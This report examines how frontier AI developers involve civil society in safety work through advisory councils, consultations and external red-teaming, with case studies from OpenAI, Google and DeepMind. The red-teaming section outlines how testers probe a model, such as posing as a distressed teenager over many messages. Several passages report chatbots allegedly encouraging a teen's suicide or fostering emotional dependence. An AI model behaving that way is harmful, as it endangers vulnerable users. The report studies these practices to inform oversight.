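# Civil-society participation in frontier AI developers' safety processes: who is represented and who bears the cost

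## How do outsiders take part in an AI developer's safety work, and why do developers ask them?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees write the rules a model should follow and look for ways it could harm people, and the companies also ask outsiders to help with this work. Some of these outsiders come from civil society, meaning groups that are neither government nor business, such as charities, rights groups, unions, faith bodies and associations of affected people. Others are academics, hired testers or ordinary users. Critics doubt that the advice changes much, and they ask whom these outsiders speak for and how much taking part demands of them, often without pay.

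Outsiders take part in a developer's safety work mainly through advisory councils, external red-teaming and consultations. An advisory council is a standing group that the company appoints to advise it, normally without power over its decisions. In external red-teaming, people who are not staff deliberately try to make a model produce harmful or unwanted output so that the developer can find and fix the faults. In a consultation, the company asks a wider group for views on how its models should behave but makes the decision itself.

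### One worry, three channels

How a chatbot replies to a teenager in distress is more than a marginal concern. The Cyberbullying Research Center cites OpenAI statistics from October 2025, according to which more than 1.2 million users of ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, discussed suicide each week. That figure covers users in general, so the number of teenagers among them is unknown.

A developer can consult an advisory council. OpenAI asked experts how to word the alert that parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. When it turned such advice into a formal well-being council, it added specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI chose the members, who can comment on a feature while it is still being designed, but the company decides what to do.

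Red-teamers usually take up the concern later, once there is a model to attack. One might pose as a fifteen-year-old, start with homework, hint at self-harm over forty messages, and note where the replies stop steering her towards help. The developer picks the testers and decides which findings should delay a release. Few testers are likely to be youth workers or bereaved parents. *Security practices in AI development* (2025), drawing on earlier work, describes a field in which crowd-workers try the easiest vulnerabilities and the experts come mostly from universities and AI companies.

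Developers consult outsiders on the written rules for their models. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. According to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, the company developed them with a single outside organization, the American Psychological Association (APA), which is the professional body of psychologists in the United States. The text remains OpenAI's own, and the company expects to keep refining it based on research, expert input and use.

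Outsiders can also examine a product without going through a channel set up by the developer. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, examined the teen version of ChatGPT using its own test accounts. Its reviewers noticed that a warm, customisable voice might conflict with the rule that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence.

### Who counts as an outsider

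Developers and researchers often put all these people under one heading, such as "external experts", which obscures the differences between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large scientific review, includes among its civil-society reviewers the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND (an American research organisation with a long record of government work) and the Royal Society (Britain's academy of sciences). It also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, which belongs with business under the definition above.

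In red-teaming, the word "external" also doesn't show whether a participant comes from civil society. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teamers, the participant labeled "External expert" has a government affiliation, and many of the other interviewees are university researchers. Sometimes the public learns even less. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave Apple no credit for external red-teaming because the company mentioned "external participants" but did not publish enough to show a detailed testing regime.

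The groups differ in whom they answer to. A contractor answers to the developer, while a user answers to nobody. An academic answers to a university and a discipline, and may want data or a publication. A charity that runs a helpline answers to its trustees, funders and callers, and may have to explain to all of them why it lent its name to a product. A developer that reports consulting fifty external experts therefore tells readers very little about whether civil society took part.

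### Four kinds of representation

Outsiders can represent other people in at least four ways. In *statistical representation*, the participants resemble a population in measured traits such as age, sex and region. For example, a developer might recruit a thousand adults who match the national census on all three. The panel would include no fifteen-year-olds, and very few of its members would have treated a suicidal patient or confided in a chatbot during a crisis. No organisation could instruct or replace the members.

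American cities in the 1960s provide better examples of the other kinds than the AI industry does. Sherry Arnstein had advised the federal housing department on citizen participation, and her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) drew on programmes meant to rebuild poor districts.

*Representation by mandate* means that a participant speaks for an organisation or constituency that can instruct or replace them. Elected city councillors have a mandate, but they may live in another part of town, know nothing of planning and have no experience of poverty. Arnstein quotes the lawyer Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people with one high school, which received no urban renewal money for years while the city's elected bodies nominally represented it.

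*Lived experience* is the knowledge a person gains from undergoing the harm or condition under discussion. Local anti-poverty agencies put a few hand-picked poor residents on their boards. They knew poverty at first hand, but they answered to no constituency and had no training in running such programmes. They were not typical either. Arnstein reports that the people who took part in the poverty programmes came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed or the young.

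In *representation by expertise*, a person takes part because of their professional knowledge. Planners in Denver saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents replied that these shopkeepers also gave credit, offered advice and cashed welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The planners had none of the other three qualifications, and their expertise led them to the wrong remedy. Psychiatrists who advise a chatbot company may be in a similar position. They know what a safe reply looks like, but may not know what a particular teenager will do after her parents receive an alert.

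### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein defined citizen participation as a redistribution of power that gives people excluded from politics and the economy a share in setting goals and spending money. She arranged what officials called participation on a ladder of eight rungs.

The bottom two rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation, where officials seat residents on rubber-stamp committees to win their support, and therapy, where officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem to be cured. Arnstein counted neither as participation. She called the next three rungs tokenism. Informing is one-way communication from officials to residents. Consultation lets residents respond through surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance that anybody will act on their views. Placation lets them advise, while those in power keep "the continued right to decide". Residents first gain real power at partnership,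 the sixth rung, where they negotiate with officials and neither side can change the ground rules alone. Under delegated power residents have the dominant say, for instance through a majority of seats, and under citizen control they run the programme.

Her account of Philadelphia describes how residents gained a partnership with the city. The city presented community leaders with a finished application for federal money, more than 400 pages long. By threatening a protest, the leaders got time to review the application and rewrote its section on participation. Their federation of neighbourhood groups won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and the power to hold back any plan until both sides had settled their differences. It also obtained a contract worth over $20,000 a month, which paid for organisers and technicians and gave citizen leaders $7 a meeting. Only about fifteen of the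 first seventy-five cities in the programme shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, residents had forced the change through angry demands. Elsewhere, people attended three to five meetings a week, and most did not know that they could be reimbursed for travel or babysitting.

By these definitions, a developer's advisory council sits at placation and its consultations one rung lower, however sincere the company may be. Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since reality might need 150 rungs and neither the powerful nor the poor formed a single bloc. The ladder is also limited for safety work because it measures only power, and a tester with no vote can still find a reply that would have hurt a child. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) lists procedural fairness, learning from participants' expertise and redistributing power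 as motives for participation. A low rung is damning for an exercise that claims to share decisions, but it matters less for one that claims only to find faults, provided somebody fixes them.

### Work, consultation and justice

Half a century later, *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applied a related criticism to AI and distinguished three kinds of participation.

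*Participation as work* is the labour that goes into a system, recognised or not. It includes the work of the crowd-workers who labelled ImageNet, a dataset behind much of image recognition, and of anyone who has sorted photographs to pass a website's security check. Much of this happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay. *Participation as consultation* is short and episodic, such as a workshop, a design sprint or a request for ideas. Cost and concerns over intellectual property discourage anything longer. *Participation as justice* is a lasting partnership for mutual benefit, in which designers work with a community instead of for it. Sloane and colleagues doubted that a company could sustain such a partnership, and thought "design justice" close to an oxymoron in a corporate setting.

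Sloane and colleagues also warned against "participation-washing". Narrowly, the term means using outsiders' involvement to make a decision look legitimate when they could not affect it, but Sloane and colleagues apply it to any exploitative or extractive involvement. The narrow sense covers a well-paid adviser whom everyone ignores. An unpaid tester whose findings the company adopts would have a complaint only in the broader sense.

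The charge rests on an argument about scale. A technology company makes money by taking a product built in one setting into many others at little extra cost. What people say in a consultation applies to the setting they had in mind, so each new setting needs new participation and a new budget. A general-purpose chatbot is about the hardest case, because it may serve a bank clerk and a suicidal schoolboy in the same week. The paper is a short conceptual piece with no measurements, but some people in the industry share the concern about participation. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors included staff of Google and DeepMind, also warned that companies could co-opt it.

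### What staff said in 2022

Little was known about how AI companies saw outside participation from the inside before *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023). The study draws on interviews with twelve people, nine from commercial AI labs and three outside specialists, held between September 2022 and January 2023. The researchers belonged to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. ChatGPT was released midway through the interviews, and the study describes the situation just before the present councils and consultations took shape.

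The staff hoped to use participation to do good and to hold the company to account, and one called it an obligation. Another thought that talking to people should make the product better and so the company more profitable. Some disliked making the commercial case, but found that they had to present work on bias and fairness as a source of revenue before colleagues would see its value.

Their list of obstacles was longer:

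- Participation takes time and money, and its results are hard to quantify. One interviewee would have liked to do more of it but put making language models truthful first. Many said that technical staff lacked the skills to work with community groups.
- Projects were "atomised". Nobody clearly owned the task, so a project tended to spring up around a particular design problem, and overstretched staff did not connect with colleagues who had done similar work.
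- Staff feared exploiting people. One parodied the result: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."
- Companies had little reason to publish what they did, since methods might count as intellectual property and publicity might backfire.
- General-purpose models gave participants nothing definite to discuss. One exercise asked members of the public about AI models at a high level; it lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result.

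The method interviewees named most often was consulting outside experts, usually about a product's design or usability. Two said companies often bring in these experts instead of lay people. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in the labs was piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide.

They also sorted the methods that interviewees had mentioned onto Arnstein's ladder, and put citizens' juries (small groups of lay people who hear evidence and deliberate) among the degrees of citizen power. That seems too high. *Going public* (Groves, 2023), the institute's longer version of the study, describes a jury of fewer than thirty people that Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, convened in 2018. It finds no clear route from the jurors' contributions to the lab's research. By Arnstein's definitions that jury was consultation, which ranks below citizen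 power, so a method's name does not determine its rung.

The team interviewed only twelve people, all in North America and Europe, after sending 47 personal invitations. Most of those who accepted already cared about the subject, which if anything strengthens the main finding, since less interested colleagues would presumably have known of fewer projects. But confidentiality could weaken the finding, because staff may have known of work they did not feel free to describe.

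### What later studies add

The largest follow-up, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system each had worked on and interviewed ten of them. Commercial motives for involving stakeholders were the most common. Of the respondents, 58% cited understanding stakeholders' needs as a reason, and 11% cited giving agency to the people the system affects.

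| Group | Respondents who said the system affects it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

There was no statistically significant link between developers expecting a system to affect a group and involving that group. Developers also brought outsiders in late, mostly to test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objective with the people it would affect.

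These percentages can't be assumed to hold for OpenAI or Anthropic, because Kallina and colleagues sampled the AI industry at large and recruited 99 of the 130 people through Prolific, an online pool of research participants. But both studies also report pressure to get particular answers from participants, and that finding is still relevant to these companies. An interviewee in the 2022 study recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer", and one in the later study described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Two accounts can't show how common this pressure is, but they do show that it happens.

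### The developers' reasons

The most obvious reason developers ask outsiders is that they lack some of the expertise they need. For example, people who train language models seldom know how to talk to a suicidal teenager. When OpenAI announced its partnership with the APA, the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, offered developmental science and clinical knowledge and described the work as a way to bring both to the people who build the systems.

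Legitimacy is a more ambitious reason for involving outsiders. OpenAI has argued, in a passage that Groves quotes, that one way to avoid an undue concentration of power is to let people who use or are affected by ChatGPT influence its rules. Consulting more psychiatrists can't achieve this, because the affected people themselves need to have a say.

Developers also want early warning, because a fault that a tester finds before release is cheaper to fix and has hurt nobody. Of the 29 organisations whose guidance on responsible AI Kallina and colleagues reviewed, 22 recommended involving stakeholders in order to anticipate risks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which relies on the same study for its picture of industry practice, adds that participation brings out safety information only where the surrounding organisation is set up to support it. A person who first sees a system as a prototype can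 get a reply changed, but it is probably too late to influence the decision to offer the product to teenagers. eWeek reports that OpenAI's rules for under-18s followed lawsuits over suicides and pressure from lawmakers and bereaved parents, so some of the warning came uninvited and after the harm that the families allege.

Finally, developers want to keep responsibility for decisions. When it introduced its council, OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The company is the defendant in those lawsuits, and it alone can withdraw a model. Advisers with a binding vote would have power without having to answer for the consequences, and some might refuse a seat on such terms. These are fair reasons for a company to keep the final decision, but it would be just as responsible if it let others choose the advisers, let the advisers set their own questions, and published what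 it did with each answer.

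## Who sits on developers' advisory councils, and can they change a decision?

Advisers seldom disagree with a developer in public, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the advice affected a decision. OpenAI's well-being council is a partial exception. In January 2026 its members objected to a feature the company planned to launch, and the Wall Street Journal learned of the objection.

### How OpenAI's council began

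In late August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. On 11 September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October, and the timing could suggest that it was responding to both.

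The dates only partly support this. OpenAI said on 2 September that it was creating a council of experts in mental health and youth development, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI’s mental health roadmap*. The FTC's inquiry came nine days later, so it can't have prompted the idea, though it may have hurried the launch. The lawsuit is harder to rule out as a cause, because it came a week before the September plan. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it had begun convening the experts "earlier this year", without naming a month.

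The council has a modest role on a broad subject. Members advise OpenAI on product, research and policy decisions, help it define and measure well-being, and suggest priorities for future safeguards. At their first in-person meeting, the week before the announcement, they met the teams they would advise. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings to follow.

OpenAI says some of the advice has had visible results. Individual members helped the company decide which parental controls to build first, before the council formally existed. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI also credited the council with work on a "trusted contact" feature, which lets an adult user name someone whom ChatGPT can notify when the user may need support. In both cases, OpenAI had already decided to act and wanted advice on how to do it well.

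### Eight experts, six of them from universities

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the eight founding members. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed only six.

| Member | Post when the council began | Country | On OpenAI's page in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School | United States | Yes |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a non-profit concerned with children and AI | Not stated | Yes |
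| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | United States | Yes |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College, and Arcade Therapeutics, a company she co-founded | United States | Yes |
| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | United States | No |
| David Mohr | Northwestern University | United States | Yes |
| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | United Kingdom | No |
| Robert Ross | Former head of The California Endowment, a health foundation | United States | Yes |

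Six of the eight members held university posts, five of them in the United States. Only Cerioli worked mainly for a civil-society organisation of the kind this report covers, although Ross had spent years in charitable health work and had already advised OpenAI through a commission on its non-profit arm. All eight were there for their professional expertise. OpenAI introduced none of them as a delegate of parents, patients or teenagers, or as someone who had experienced the harms under discussion.

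None of the council's eight members came from an institution in Asia, Africa or Latin America. A group that small could never be statistically representative of ChatGPT's users, who numbered more than 900 million a week by February 2026. But teenagers' family lives, the help available nearby and the shame attached to mental illness all vary by country, so advice almost entirely from American institutions will suit some users better than others.

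The members' views of technology ranged from enthusiastic to critical. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed their earlier statements. Przybylski had co-written a study disputing that internet access had broadly damaged mental health, and Johansen saw great potential for AI in mental health support. Mohr had long favoured digital tools for people who can't get to a therapist, but doubted that a chatbot could act as one. Dennis-Tiwary had called the use of such unreliable technology among children a matter of "immense ethical concern".

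### The missing specialist

Belanger's main criticism was about suicide prevention. None of the council's eight members was primarily a specialist in it, although a suicide lawsuit was pending when OpenAI announced the council. The month before the launch, dozens of suicide-prevention specialists had urged the company to consult people who knew what decades of research and lived experience had shown to work.

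De Choudhury came closest to being a suicide-prevention specialist. She uses computational methods to study mental health, and a 2023 study of hers, which the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention helped fund, noted that therapy chatbots then detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time. Mohr works on depression. Their expertise overlaps with suicide prevention, but someone who has run a crisis line or followed up with patients after a suicide attempt knows other things, such as what callers do after they hang up.

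OpenAI may get this knowledge from outside the council. It also consults what it calls the Global Physician Network, which by September 2025 had involved more than 90 physicians in 30 countries, and some of the clinicians who test ChatGPT's replies work in crisis intervention. Their expertise can inform the wording of replies, but it is less of a substitute on product policy, because OpenAI says the council will advise on that. Whether to offer a feature can matter more to a suicidal user than how the chatbot phrases a reply.

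### Two departures and an unknown fee

The June 2026 copy of OpenAI's page still carries its original date of October 2025 and does not explain why Johansen and Przybylski are missing. Johansen is probably missing because she joined OpenAI's staff. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, lists her as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. OpenAI does not say there when she joined or mention her time on the council, so the link is an inference. No public reason has emerged for Przybylski's absence, and the absence alone is not evidence of a disagreement.

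An adviser who joins the company may well gain influence, since she can attend the meetings where staff decide product policy, but she is no longer an outsider. A council that loses members this way needs a public method of replacing them, and OpenAI has not described one.

OpenAI also has not disclosed whether it pays members. The announcement doesn't mention pay, and no later disclosure has come to light. Belanger wrote that OpenAI had "hired" the experts, but the word seems to be used loosely and doesn't establish that they are paid. Without the terms, readers can't judge whether members could lose income by objecting or are volunteering their time.

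### The dispute over "adult mode"

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report, traces OpenAI's caution about sexual content to early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Executives noticed then that much of the traffic from one business customer, a text adventure game called AI Dungeon, was sexual. The game sometimes steered players into violent sexual exploitation that they had not asked for. OpenAI removed the game from its platform and banned erotic content in its first content policies late that year. Some employees also feared that erotica would crowd out every other use of the technology.

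Others at OpenAI thought the ban was hard to defend, since adults can read erotic fiction. Some staff saw in it the same reasoning that had once kept gay and transgender topics out of public view. From mid-2024, the company said it was exploring how to allow such content in age-appropriate contexts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan in October 2025, arguing that the company should treat adults like adults. He also suggested that the change would bring growth and revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he posted the announcement hours after OpenAI introduced the council, without warning his own staff.

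OpenAI decided to go ahead with the feature despite council members' strong reservations. When the members met company representatives for an update in January 2026, they were, in the Journal's words, "unanimous—and furious". Their main concerns were that erotic conversation could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member recalled users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

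This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who may have had a side in the argument, and its most quotable remark is one member's. It is also easy to exaggerate. The Decoder reports that the board voted unanimously against the feature, whereas the Journal reports that the members agreed and mentions no vote. A formal vote would suggest that the council had a procedure for making decisions, and nothing OpenAI has published gives it one. "Unanimous" doesn't necessarily mean eight people, since it is unclear when the two missing members left. Still, the members had disagreed in print about how much harm technology does, so their agreement here carries some weight.

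The worry about minors was supported by early results from OpenAI's age-estimation system, which at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. If the error rate held across all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million as adults, though many of those would never have asked for erotica. A company spokeswoman replied that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be foolproof. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video, and to monitor long-term effects. It also trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships.

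OpenAI had considered the council's two objections, and some of its own staff shared them. Internal documents that the Journal reviewed listed the risks of compulsive use, emotional over-reliance, a drift towards more extreme material and the displacement of real relationships. OpenAI and its advisers disagreed about whether safeguards could reduce those risks enough to launch, which depends partly on evidence and partly on how much risk is tolerable for the sake of adults' freedom. Psychologists can help with the evidence, but neither they nor a company that expects to earn money from the feature has special authority on how much risk to accept.

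### Who stopped it?

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch, planned for the first quarter, saying it was putting other products first. People familiar with the decision told the Journal that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed. Later that month OpenAI delayed the launch indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, attributed the indefinite delay to resistance from staff and investors. Staff worried about unhealthy attachment and about exposing minors to sexual material, while investors saw a large risk for a small commercial gain. OpenAI had also struggled to train models on sexual content after years of training them to avoid it, and it said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats before deciding.

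Commercial strategy also played a part. Thubron notes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI closed its Sora video app in the same month as the decision, when it was dropping what it called "side quests" to concentrate on products for businesses. He also reports that a vice-president of product policy had spoken out against adult mode and that OpenAI later fired her. OpenAI says it fired her over a sex-discrimination allegation, which she denies, and not over her opposition.

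None of these accounts names the council as a cause of the hold, though it may still have had an effect. Its members raised the same concerns as the staff, and an employee arguing against the feature could have cited up to eight outside experts. The Journal's report also appeared between the first delay and the indefinite one, and investors may have read it. But the council's influence should have been clearest in January, when OpenAI had heard its objection and chose to continue. OpenAI put the feature on hold about two months later, after people with more leverage had objected or the company's priorities had changed.

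The plan is on hold, but OpenAI could revive it, and nothing the company has published would require it to go back to the council first. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's usual restrictions on erotic content still applied.

### Google's council, which never met

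On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, then Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It was to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google chose every member itself, and people inside the company rejected the choice.

Google's council also had eight members, from a wider range of places than OpenAI's. Five were academics, at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, Bath and Oxford in Britain, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences. The others were William Burns, a former American diplomat who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation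 in Washington. Google specified that all members, including the two heads of policy institutes, would give their own views and not speak for their institutions.

James's appointment led to the end of the council. More than 2,000 Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to remove her because of her public positions on transgender rights and immigration. Her defenders could reply that a council on technology used by everybody should include a conservative, and that Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives. Her critics thought a company shouldn't seek advice on fairness from someone who, in their view, opposes equal treatment for some of the people affected. Alessandro Acquisti, the member from Carnegie Mellon, withdrew within days. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

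The employees and the company were arguing about representation without an agreed rule for it. If the council had consisted of experts in machine-learning fairness, James would have had no obvious claim to a seat. If it was meant to represent political opinion, one conservative chosen by Google could hardly represent millions of people, and transgender people had as good a claim to a place. A published selection procedure would have let the company defend its choices by more than its own preferences, though it would not have ended the disagreement.

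As with adult mode, the objection that made a difference came from employees. They can leave, refuse work or talk to reporters, and they are expensive to replace. Council members who meet four times a year have much less bargaining power.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, set up the oldest and strongest of the three bodies. In 2016 it created a health division and appointed nine Independent Reviewers to scrutinise it. The division had a deal with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to build Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. It had received the records of about 1.6 million patients for this work, mostly without their knowledge, and the arrangement was already controversial.

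Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the reviewers. They included Richard Horton, who edited the medical journal The Lancet, and Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot who had founded a patient-safety charity after his wife died following errors in a routine operation. Bromiley had both lived experience and a connection with civil society, but DeepMind picked the panel and no patients' group could remove him.

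The reviewers appear to have begun as unpaid volunteers, but they had a budget for their own work. They used some of it to hire an outside firm to test the security of DeepMind's systems, so they did not have to rely on the company's assurances. They could also question staff, choose their topics and publish an annual report. In the first report, in July 2017, they said the original data agreement with the Royal Free lacked clarity. In the second, in June 2018, they warned that DeepMind Health could gain excessive monopoly power and asked for more openness about its business model and its relationship with Google's parent company, Alphabet.

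The published reports gave outsiders something to quote, but they did not give the reviewers control over DeepMind's decisions. The finding with legal force came from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, which ruled two days before the first report that the Royal Free had broken data-protection law in how it handed over the records. In November 2018, five months after the reviewers had raised the question of Alphabet, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google. A spokesperson said the panel had been a structure for a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global one. The reviewers could not stop the move or the abolition of their panel.

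### Five powers

An adviser's influence depends on what the adviser can do when the company disagrees. Five powers matter most here, and a council can have some of them without the rest:

- *Seeing internal information* means access to plans, test results and staff before the company has made its choice.
- *Setting the agenda* means that members can put a subject on the table that the company would rather leave off it.
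- *Publishing* means that they can release their advice without asking permission.
- *Receiving a reasoned reply* means that the company must say whether it accepts the advice and why.
- *Blocking* means that a launch can't go ahead, or can't go ahead yet, against the council's objection.

| Power | OpenAI's council | Google's council | DeepMind Health's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| See internal information | In part; staff brief members on plans | Never tested | Yes |
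| Set the agenda | Members may pose questions; no known right to add a topic | Google named the themes | Yes |
| Publish | No known right | Google planned to publish a summary | Yes, in annual reports |
| Receive a reasoned reply | No known commitment | No known commitment | DeepMind responded, apparently by choice |
| Block | No | No | No |

Several cells in the OpenAI column record what the company has published, and members' private terms may be better or worse. For example, members may have signed confidentiality agreements or been promised access to test results.

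The adult-mode dispute shows how access to internal data and a right to set the agenda could have helped council members. It is not known whether they saw the 12% error rate in January. Without that figure, they could say only that some minors would get through, which OpenAI already conceded. Knowing it would have let them ask what rate the company would accept and how it had arrived at that number. A right to set the agenda would have let them raise erotica in October, when Altman posted about it on the same day OpenAI introduced them to the public. Belanger noted that OpenAI's description of the early discussions focused on how ChatGPT might benefit people.

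If the council had been able to publish, its members could have put their names to the objection in January and explained their reasons in full. Instead, the public learned of it in March from anonymous sources, mostly as one vivid phrase. If OpenAI had been required to reply, it would have had to explain how its safeguards addressed the concern about dependence, which it has discussed much less than age checks. If the council had been able to block the feature, it would have stopped it in January for as long as the members kept objecting.

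Publication and a reasoned reply seem to offer the best trade-off of the five. They leave the decision with the company and burden it with little more than some embarrassment and the work of writing down its reasons. They would also let outsiders check afterwards whether the advice was good, which matters because advisers can be wrong too. Access to information comes first, since there is little point in publishing an uninformed opinion.

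### The case for advice without power

OpenAI's responsibility for the outcome is one reason to leave it the final say, but there are also practical reasons. Eight part-time experts would make poor regulators, because they see a small share of the company's work, nobody elected them, and a veto would let them impose their own view of what adults may read. A veto might also make their advice worse, since a company will choose agreeable advisers if it has to obey them and can appoint more difficult ones if it only has to listen.

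There are also arguments for confidentiality. A developer will not show outsiders an unfinished product if they may describe it to the press, and advisers may speak more bluntly in private. The remark about a suicide coach probably would not have appeared in a document that the members drafted together for publication. The leak gave OpenAI's managers some reason to tell the council less about the next contentious feature, which would leave its members worse informed.

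The need for secrecy can be even greater when the subject is a model nobody outside the developer has used. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI introduced what it calls an independent group to guide how the company reviews and communicates mathematical results from AI. According to OpenAI, an unreleased internal model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Mathematicians can hardly advise on announcing such results without seeing them first, and they would have to keep them confidential until the announcement.

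These reasons justify keeping drafts, trade secrets and individual remarks private for a time, but they don't justify hiding a council's final recommendations or what the company did about them. DeepMind Health handled patient records and commercial contracts, which are about as sensitive as an unreleased chatbot feature, and its reviewers still published twice. OpenAI could keep its meetings private and publish a short list of recommendations and its answers after it launches or drops a feature. A company is also much less accountable if the people it answers to never learn which warnings it rejected.

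Members of a weak council can still resign and say why, without the company's permission. Acquisti left Google's council within days, which made it harder to defend. Resigning works best for members with a reputation and a salary elsewhere. But a member who resigns over one feature will have no say in how the company designs the next, and OpenAI was consulting its council on another feature, trusted contacts, within weeks of the January meeting.

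## Who is invited to red-team models, and who decides what they test?

External red-teamers can test a model themselves, whereas an advisory council may only hear about it. If the model does something alarming, red-teamers can record it and the developer can try to reproduce it, so they don't need to persuade anyone that the fault exists. But they have to test the right things to find a fault, and the developer has a lot of influence over what they test.

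OpenAI has used outside testers for its major models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company plans and runs this testing. Since this is OpenAI's own account, it is better evidence of who makes the decisions than of how well the testing works.

### From a list of risks to an automated test

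Staff first choose which risks to test, based on early test results, earlier problems with content policies and how they expect people to use the model. For each area, they ask what could go wrong, whom it could harm and who or what could cause it. Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams generally make the first decisions because they know the model best at that point. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, misleading pictures and biased portrayals mattered more.

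Outside red-teamers can add to the list of risks to test once they start work. GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI says red-teaming uncovered this new risk, and it built safeguards and tests in response.

But the first questions still influence what testers notice. The paper's sample question on self-harm is whether the model refuses to give answers that would enable it. Someone who runs a helpline might also ask whether the reply keeps a frightened person talking, which a curt refusal could fail to do while still passing OpenAI's test. OpenAI calls its questions illustrative and wants testers to help shape them, so she could raise this point if the company invited her to take part.

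OpenAI chooses testers to suit the risks it has listed, and may also consider their gender, age, education, location and languages. Ahmad and colleagues' examples of external testers are individuals with relevant expertise, academic groups and organisations that specialise in red-teaming. A charity worker could qualify as an expert, but none of the examples is an organisation that chooses its own delegate.

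The company then decides which version of the model the testers will use. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do while there is still time to respond, though further training may make the findings obsolete. The finished product shows what users will experience, including the company's monitoring and enforcement, but if it is already on sale, users have already been exposed to any faults the testers find. A group needs early access to influence whether a feature goes ahead, but needs the finished product to learn what teenagers will see.

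Staff also write the instructions and choose the software. In exploratory exercises, testers can often try whatever they like. In structured ones, OpenAI may specify the risks, the kind of person who might cause the harm and the format for reporting it. A typical report contains the prompt, the model's reply, a category of harm, and a severity rating with the tester's reasons. This format works well for a single harmful answer, but a user's growing dependence on a chatbot over several weeks is much harder to record. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the format will have to change as conversations become longer and more complex.

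OpenAI's teams compare the findings with the company's policies. If no policy covers a finding, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. The paper acknowledges that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but describes no procedure for resolving this.

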